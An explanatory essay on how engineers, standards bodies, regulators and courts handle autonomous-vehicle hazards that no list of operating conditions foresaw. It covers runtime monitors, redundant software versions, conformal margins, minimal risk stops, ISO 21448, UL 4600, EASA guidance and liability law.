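Engineers cannot easily prove anything about a large neural network that drives a car. The Simplex architecture lets them use one anyway by pairing it with a simple controller that they can verify. A monitor repeatedly checks whether the simple controller could still keep the car safe if it took over now. The monitor switches control to the simple controller just before a takeover would come too late to keep the car safe.

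Suppose the simple controller only brakes, at 5 m/s², and switching takes 0.2 seconds. At 50 km/h the car covers 2.8 metres during the switch and needs 19.3 metres to stop, so the monitor must switch at least 22.1 metres from an obstacle. As long as the monitor keeps recalculating this distance for the car's current speed, the neural network can brake or accelerate in any way before that point, and nobody has to list the conditions that might cause it to make mistakes.

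But the boundary comes from a model of the car and the road. If the road is wet and the car slows at only 3 m/s², a switch at 22.1 metres comes too late, and the car hits the obstacle at about 32 km/h. The monitor also has to detect the obstacle. If it uses the same detector as the neural network, it will miss the pedestrian in costume too. Simplex protects against unlisted reasons for bad decisions, but not against unlisted conditions that affect the brakes or the sensors.

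### Several versions of one system

A second detector could help if it fails on different occasions from the first. If each misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same person only once in 100 million.

The carnival example shows how fragile this calculation is. Give the car two of that example's detectors, and assume that their misses are independent among people in costume (0.1% of pedestrians in an ordinary week) and among everyone else. The share of pedestrians that both detectors miss is

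0.1% × (5%)² + 99.9% × (0.005%)² ≈ 2.5 in a million.

This is 250 times the rate expected from independence, because costumes are difficult for both detectors.

#### Twenty-seven programs

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

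Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9% of cases.

Two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Some students had made the same mistake, such as checking for only one of the two angles, zero and 180 degrees, at which three points lie on a straight line. All the shared mistakes that Knight and Leveson examined in a preliminary analysis involved students from both universities, so keeping the teams apart had not prevented them.

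Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the programming in Knight and Leveson's experiment had been too casual. They cited their own experiment with six programs, where the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson replied that different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and that Avizienis's team had not reported a test of independence.

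The reply is convincing on this point. It also cites a NASA study of 20 programs, developed by a method very similar to that of Avizienis's team. That study also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, and one of the critics, John Kelly, had taken part in it. But Knight and Leveson had claimed only that failures were not independent, for one fairly short program. They had not claimed that voting was useless, and their own data show that it helped.

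*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. It used 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests. The programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many used the wrong circle in the same geometric calculation.

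| Experiment | Programs | Average failures per million, one program | Average failures per million, three programs voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 700 | 40 |
| NASA | 20 | 6,000 | 200 |
| Ron and colleagues | 48 | 387 | 131 |

Voting reduced failures in all three experiments, but by much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. Judging by their individual failure rates, groups of three of Knight and Leveson's programs would then have averaged about one failure per million, but the observed average was 40. In the experiment with AI systems, most of the improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 programs averaged 173 failures, not far above the average of 131 for groups of three.

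Diverse redundancy uses separately developed versions of a program and assumes that they seldom fail together. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that versions fail independently in systems that must almost never fail. Versions written to the same specification also share its omissions.

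Protection that works by a different physical mechanism is more promising. In Hansson's example, Sweden's planned store for nuclear waste puts copper canisters in clay, deep in rock, so the clay may still hold the waste if the copper fails for an unknown reason. A car with both radar and cameras is similar, provided its software can act on a radar signal when the cameras show an empty road.

### Margins taken from past errors

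Conformal prediction turns a record of a system's errors into a margin with a guaranteed success rate. Suppose a car estimates the distance to pedestrians, and engineers measure the error in 99 recorded cases, called the calibration set. They take the 95th smallest error, say 1.8 metres. The next error will be at most 1.8 metres with at least 95% probability, so the car can leave that much extra room.

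The argument works without a list of conditions or a formula for how errors are distributed, as long as the new case is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to hold any rank from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case it cannot exceed the margin.

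For n recorded errors, sorted from smallest to largest, and a permitted failure rate α, engineers set the margin to the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This position exists only if n + 1 is at least 1/α. A guarantee of at most one failure in a million therefore needs at least 999,999 recorded cases, and with fewer the margin is infinite.

The guarantee, like the detector's average miss rate, can hide a group for which the margin nearly always fails. Suppose 4% of pedestrians wear costumes and the margin is too small for all of them. The margin can still succeed 95% of the time overall if it fails for only about 1% of everyone else. During carnival, when 20% wear costumes, its success rate falls to about 79%. The new cases are no longer exchangeable with the recorded ones, and the calculation does not detect this.

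Some versions of the method widen the margin after each error they detect. This helps with a lasting change, but only after some errors have happened, and only if the car later obtains the true distance.

### When stopping is not safe

A dead man's handle stops a train if the driver falls asleep or faints, even from a cause no doctor has ever described. Driverless cars have a similar fallback, the minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

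Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 reasons for such a stop. One group, "unexpected, unconsidered by design", includes combinations of events that nobody could have imagined. The vehicle can use the same manoeuvre in every case, but only if something triggers it, and a pedestrian the detector misses will not trigger it.

Kröger and Brettin also stress that a minimal risk condition is not necessarily a safe state, because it may only be the least dangerous option available. Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h in the same lane and the one in front brakes hard. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car will hit the first unless it was at least 20.8 metres behind. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier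 simulation study by several of the same researchers found that straight-line braking on an urban road could be unsafe for this reason.

The fallback therefore has its own operating domain. Brettin and colleagues show what happens if designers ignore it. A remote operator steers a car through a construction site that its software cannot handle. If the radio link then fails, the operator cannot stop the car properly, and the software is outside the conditions in which it can stop the car properly itself.

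They propose that a vehicle should drive, with or without a remote operator, only where it can still carry out an adequate minimal risk manoeuvre. This rule is sensible, but engineers then have to describe where such a manoeuvre is possible. Their description would have to cover the traffic behind, the space beside the road and whether an ambulance needs to pass. It will probably be shorter than the description for a whole journey, since stopping involves fewer tasks, but it can also omit an attribute.

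#### Starting again

A vehicle that has stopped must also start again at some point. Under EU rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave a minimal risk condition only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone. Kröger and Brettin find that the rules and standards give almost no detail on how to do this, or on what should happen if the cause remains.

An operator can check whether fog has lifted, but can't confirm that a condition has ended if nobody has identified it. Kröger and Brettin also consider mistakes likely because operators may have to understand the situation quickly after long periods with little to do, perhaps while supervising several cars.

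#### Stops in service

Tandon and colleagues collected reported incidents from 2022 to 2026. After a fatal shooting in Austin in 2026, a driverless car stopped in the road and obstructed an ambulance crew until responders moved it by hand. Earlier, several cars in Austin pulled over because of a storm and partly blocked traffic, including a ramp.

*NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that the US regulator identified a pattern of such interference and demanded a solution from manufacturers. Texas tightened its rules after robotaxis blocked first responders, according to *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (EMS1, 2026).

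Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) reports that police or firefighters have had to move stranded Waymo cars at least six times. In August 2025, a highway patrol officer drove one of them off a motorway about half an hour after the call for help. Blasting News, which is not a strong source, adds that Waymo declined to say how often such interventions happen.

Without that number, nobody outside the company can calculate how often a stop causes trouble. These collections also leave out the stops that prevented a crash, because a car that waits harmlessly at the kerb rarely makes the news. They do show that stopping can endanger people the car never touches. Even a low rate matters in a large fleet. If 3,000 cars each drive 200 kilometres a day and make one unplanned stop every 1,000 kilometres, the fleet makes 600 unplanned stops a day. If 1% of those stops block an emergency vehicle, that happens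 six times a day.

Tandon and colleagues recommend teaching cars to recognise authority and follow spoken instructions and gestures, with help from remote staff. This could prevent many of the incidents they collected. But the fallback would then depend on recognising police officers, firefighters and roadworkers in all their variety, so designers would again need descriptions of the world.

### What the measures cost

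Never driving a car would remove the need for a list of operating conditions. If the car is to be used, engineers have to decide how much speed and availability to give up for protection against causes they cannot name.

Driving at 30 km/h instead of 50 lengthens a 10-kilometre trip from 12 minutes to 20. Larger braking margins make a car stop for more objects that would never have been in its way. Fallbacks also reduce availability, and other traffic can make a stop last much longer than planned. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reports that crowds and road closures trapped about a dozen Waymo cars in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, some until their batteries ran out. Tow trucks had to remove several of them.

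Taking a system out of service can also create risk. When Waymo suspends its service because of floods or roadworks, some passengers will drive themselves or take a taxi. If Waymo's own comparisons with human drivers are right, the risk in those other cars offsets part of the risk that the suspension avoids, unless people cancel their trips.

Hansson illustrates this kind of trade-off with an imaginary ship that its builder considers unsinkable. According to an analysis, lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they were expected to save. He argues that a good engineer would install them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong. The Titanic, whose builders relied on watertight compartments, had lifeboats for only about half the people on board.

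A small doubt about the analysis is enough to change the result. Suppose the analysis gives a 1 in a billion chance of sinking on each voyage, but there is a 1% chance that it has overlooked something that would raise the risk to 1 in 100,000. The overall chance of sinking is then about 100 times higher, and the cost per life saved falls to about $10 million. Nobody can measure the 1%, since it is a probability for the catch-all hypothesis, but an engineer who used zero would be claiming that the analysis had missed nothing.

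The same doubt does not justify every precaution, because each further step tends to have greater drawbacks and add less protection. On the 10-kilometre trip, slowing from 50 to 30 km/h adds 8 minutes and removes 64% of the original kinetic energy. Slowing again from 30 to 10 km/h adds 40 minutes and removes another 32%, which is ten times as much added time per percentage point.

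## What do standards and regulators accept in place of proof of completeness?

Even after adding margins and fallbacks, engineers must decide when to stop searching for conditions and release the vehicle. Standards let them do this without proving the list is complete, if they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### How ISO 21448 ends the search

Developers who follow ISO 21448 first set an acceptance criterion, which ISO defines as representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk. It can be a number derived from traffic statistics, such as one accident per so many kilometres, or a comparison. For example, if a lane-keeping system steers when it shouldn't, developers might accept a sideways push no stronger than a gust of wind, because drivers already cope with gusts. The standard defines unreasonable risk by reference to "valid societal moral concepts" and gives no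 number.

Developers then set a validation target, a value they can use to argue that the criterion is met, such as an endurance run of a certain length without hazardous behaviour. Suppose the criterion allows needless hard braking to injure someone at most once every 100 million km. In recorded drives, another vehicle follows closely in one of every ten such cases, and one in ten of those would cause an injury. The car may then brake needlessly at most once every million km, since

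1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100,000,000.

By the rule of three, 3 million km without needless braking would support this rate with 95% confidence.

The run also covers unlisted conditions that occur on the test roads. The two factors of one in ten are less reliable. If an unlisted condition triggers the braking only in dense traffic, another vehicle may always be close behind when the car brakes. The car could then brake needlessly only once every million km and still injure someone every 10 million km, ten times as often as the criterion allows.

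Developers argue that unknown hazardous scenarios are rare enough, not that there are none. ISO notes that a gap in a specification can be known or unknown at any point in a system's life. The first full edition of ISO 21448, published in June 2022, replaced a 2019 predecessor and added a clause on monitoring vehicles after release.

### Is the specification complete enough at release?

Koopman and Widen acknowledge that ISO 21448 allows for repeated improvement, but they object that it still presumes developers will have removed unreasonable risk by the first release. This may be impossible if hazards have a heavy tail, with many kinds too rare to appear before release.

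ISO 21448 requires a low enough risk, not a complete specification. An endurance run measures the combined rate of all hazards, including very rare ones. Any rule that permits release also depends on assuming some level of safety on the day of release.

This reply works for frequent, mild harm but not for deaths. The rule of three would require hundreds of millions of fatality-free miles, which no developer can drive before release. The argument about deaths therefore has to depend on known hazards and on assumptions about unknown ones, which is the weakness Koopman and Widen identify.

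They also criticise the industry for assessing each hazard separately. Suppose the limit for any one hazard is one injury per 100 million km, and 1,000 rare hazards each cause one injury per billion km. Each hazard is at a tenth of the limit, but together they cause one injury per million km.

### Safety arguments in UL 4600 and the York guidance

UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up these risks. Its central document is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. According to Koopman and Widen, UL 4600 gives developers long lists of prompts about unusual features of the operating domain, but these lists have the same limits as any checklist.

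UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, also allows for substantial uncertainty at release. Companies must use safety performance indicators and feedback from the field to find risks they did not foresee. Koopman was the standard's principal author, so his comparison of it with ISO 21448 is not neutral. ISO 21448's clause on monitoring has also narrowed the difference between the two standards.

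UL 4600 leaves companies considerable freedom because each defines acceptable risk in its own safety case. Koopman and Widen warn that companies concerned mainly with compliance will interpret a standard's definitions in whichever way costs least.

They propose removing the words "given environment" from the definition of a safety case. A company would then have to argue that its vehicle is acceptably safe wherever it ends up, even if all the vehicle can do there is stop. The company could no longer dismiss an accident as outside the declared domain, but the vehicle would still need something to trigger the stop.

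Two guides from researchers at the University of York explain how to write safety arguments. AMLAS (2021) covers machine-learned components, and SACE (2022) covers whole autonomous systems in complex environments. Under SACE, developers define the operating context and justify their definition, and a separate stage covers operation outside that context. Both guides provide argument templates, while UL 4600 leaves the form of the argument largely to the developer. A template makes it harder to leave out the claim that the operating context is well defined, but the developer still has to find evidence for it.

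### A "correct and complete" domain in aviation

In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses stronger language, calling a "correct and complete" definition of the ODD a prerequisite for good datasets.

EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system, which covers conditions such as weather and geography, from the ODD of its machine-learned part, which can add properties of the sensor data, such as brightness, contrast and blur caused by vibration. This can help with omitted attributes, because a limit on blur applies whether or not anyone has listed the cause. It does not help with a pedestrian in costume, because the image can still be sharp.

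To show completeness, applicants should take the attributes from industry standards and have experts review the attributes, their ranges and the links between them. Strigini's doubts about expert judgement apply to these reviews.

Applicants may also stop refining the ODD once the model meets its performance requirements. This is partly circular, because they collect the training and test data according to the same ODD. If the ODD has no attribute for smoke, the data may contain no smoke, and the model can still meet its requirements.

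At first, EASA will also not accept machine-learned parts that contain items at the two highest design assurance levels, which apply where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. EASA says this is because experience is limited and methods of showing compliance are immature, but the restriction also limits the harm that an omitted attribute could cause.

Researchers have tried to make these objectives more practical. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's operation into requirements for its machine-learned part. In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe (2026) proposes describing the ODD as a set of scenarios and linking each one to recorded data, so that a program could find scenarios with no data. This checks the dataset's completeness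 against the ODD, so it would miss an attribute omitted from the ODD, since no scenario would include it.

None of this is binding yet. Issue 02 covers AI that assists people or works with them. EASA (2026) has since proposed Issue 03, which adds systems that can operate with no person present, and invited comments until 12 August 2026. In a separate formal rulemaking process, the agency published its first proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes that proposal as a response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency had not yet responded to comments and that a second proposal would apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

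### Building confidence by removing doubts

A safety argument can cite a lot of evidence and still overlook an obvious objection. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, developed eliminative argumentation to address this. Engineers using it gain confidence in a claim by finding and eliminating reasons to doubt it, called defeaters.

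A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the claim follows from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound. If engineers have identified eight defeaters and eliminated five, they express their confidence as 5|8.

A score of 8|8 means only that no identified doubt remains. If somebody thinks of a ninth doubt, the score becomes 8|9. The list of defeaters can therefore be incomplete for the same reason as the list of operating conditions.

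Assurance 2.0, developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, requires engineers to include their remaining doubts in the safety case. Each step of the argument should be deductive where possible, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. An engineer who reasons from "we found no other conditions" to "there are no other conditions" therefore has to state the missing premise that the search would have found them. Engineers also record the defeaters they considered, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and how they answered them. Any defeaters they cannot eliminate become residual doubts, and they have to judge whether the possible consequences are acceptable.

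### One argument and its defeaters

Suppose a company runs a driverless shuttle at 20 km/h on a fixed route through a town. Its analysts checked the list of operating conditions against a road taxonomy and the sensors' known weaknesses and found nothing missing. They also sorted a year of recordings from the route, and every event fitted an attribute already on the list. The company concludes that the list includes every relevant condition.

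| Defeater | What it puts in doubt | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The town holds a carnival, and the list has no attribute for costumes | The claim | Add the attribute and test it, or suspend the service during carnival |
| The analysts may have filed strange events under familiar labels | The evidence from recordings | Someone else sorts a sample without seeing the first labels |
| The same analysts did both searches and may have missed the same things twice | The inference | Test whether they can restore conditions deleted from a copy of the list, and bring in people with other backgrounds |
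| The road, the sensors or the software may change | The inference | Repeat the analysis after each change |
| There may be a relevant condition that has not yet occurred on the route and that no analyst has considered | The inference | No available evidence would eliminate it |

If the company answers the first four defeaters, its confidence is 4|5. The carnival, unlike the other defeaters, proves the original claim false. The company can add costumes to the list, but it then has to defend a new claim about the longer list.

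The last defeater becomes a residual doubt. Under Assurance 2.0, the company would have to consider how bad the result could be. At 20 km/h the shuttle has 16% of the kinetic energy it would have at 50 km/h, which limits the harm from hitting someone but not the harm from blocking an ambulance. The company cannot defend the claim that every relevant condition is listed, but it may be able to defend the weaker claim that unlisted conditions add little risk on this route at this speed.

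A weakness of the method is that the people who write an argument can choose defeaters they already know how to answer. Outsiders, such as local bus drivers and paramedics, have less reason to do so.

### What a company should have foreseen

The law of negligence, like these standards, does not require a complete list. Broadly, a company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care against harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen. A court therefore examines how diligently the company looked for the danger.

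In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that reasonable care requires a precaution if its cost, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Suppose another search for conditions would cost $200,000 and has a 5% chance of preventing an accident that would cause $10 million in harm. The expected benefit is $500,000, so the company should carry out the search.

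That 5% can only be a guess, so a court can instead consider what the company could have learned from earlier accidents, published checklists and people who know the roads.

Courts also generally require only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not every detail of how it happened. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a British case from 1963, a boy was burned when a paraffin lamp fell into an unattended manhole and caused an explosion. The workers' employer was liable because burns from the lamps were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. By the same reasoning, a company might still be liable if its vehicle hit a pedestrian in a carnival costume, even though nobody had thought of costumes.

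Koopman and Widen report that Cruise tried to portray the dragging of a pedestrian in San Francisco as an unforeseeable freak event. The exact sequence was unusual, but it was easy to foresee the danger of moving a car without first locating the person it has just hit.

In ISO 21448, foreseeability also determines which kinds of misuse developers must consider. They can leave out deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, but excluding a condition in the manual is not enough. Switching on a system outside the domain stated in its manual counts as misuse, and developers must treat that misuse as a potential triggering condition if it is reasonably foreseeable.

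#### Who pays for the unforeseeable

If negligence is the only basis for a claim, injured people or their own insurers bear the loss from a danger nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Other rules shift some of this loss to manufacturers or the vehicle's insurer.

Under EU product liability law, an injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. But the manufacturer can generally escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The manufacturer cannot defend itself by showing only that its own engineers hadn't read the relevant research.

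A new directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly includes software. It also extends this test to the period when the manufacturer still controls the product, for example through updates. A company would therefore find it harder to plead ignorance of a dangerous condition that it could have discovered from its fleet's records after the sale.

Under a 2018 British law, the insurer of an automated vehicle generally compensates the victim first if the vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. If nobody could have foreseen the cause, the insurer may have to bear the loss, which it can spread over many premiums.

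### What vehicle rules ask about unlisted conditions

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, also relies on foreseeability. An active system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A collision in an unlisted condition therefore breaches this requirement only if the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen it and the system could have prevented it. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a broader draft regulation on automated driving. The draft relies on a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and monitoring in service.

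In the United States, NHTSA can act when a vehicle fails a federal standard or has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen write that the agency identifies such defects from patterns of incidents. These patterns can reveal a condition missing from the manufacturer's list, but usually only after several incidents.

California's 2018 rules asked manufacturers to name commonly occurring conditions, such as snow, fog and construction zones, in which their vehicles could not drive reliably. Because the rules covered only common conditions, they did not ask for most of the conditions that a list is likely to omit. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced a comprehensive update to the rules on 28 April 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's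 April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls the update the most significant change since the DMV first permitted driverless testing and deployment in 2018.

The law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) describes stricter requirements for permits, safety cases and reporting. Manufacturers must report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled, according to Automotive Fleet. Reports of hard braking could give the DMV early warning of safety problems.

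The DMV can also limit how many vehicles a manufacturer operates, and where, how fast and in what weather they may drive. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports that repeated or severe violations can lead to increasingly strict measures, up to the loss of permission to operate.

The DMV can restrict location, speed and weather before anyone has explained a failure. Its freeway ban on Waymo in November 2026, for example, did not depend on knowing why the cars entered closed lanes. But these are all listed attributes, so the DMV could not use them to exclude people in costume directly, though it could keep the cars away from a carnival.

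A limit on fleet size reduces exposure to every condition, listed or not. Suppose an unlisted condition causes one injury per million miles, each car drives 100 miles a day, and investigators need 30 days to find the cause after the first injury. A fleet of 3,000 cars would cause about nine more injuries in that time. A fleet of 100 cars would cause 0.3 on average, so investigators would probably find the cause before anyone else was hurt.
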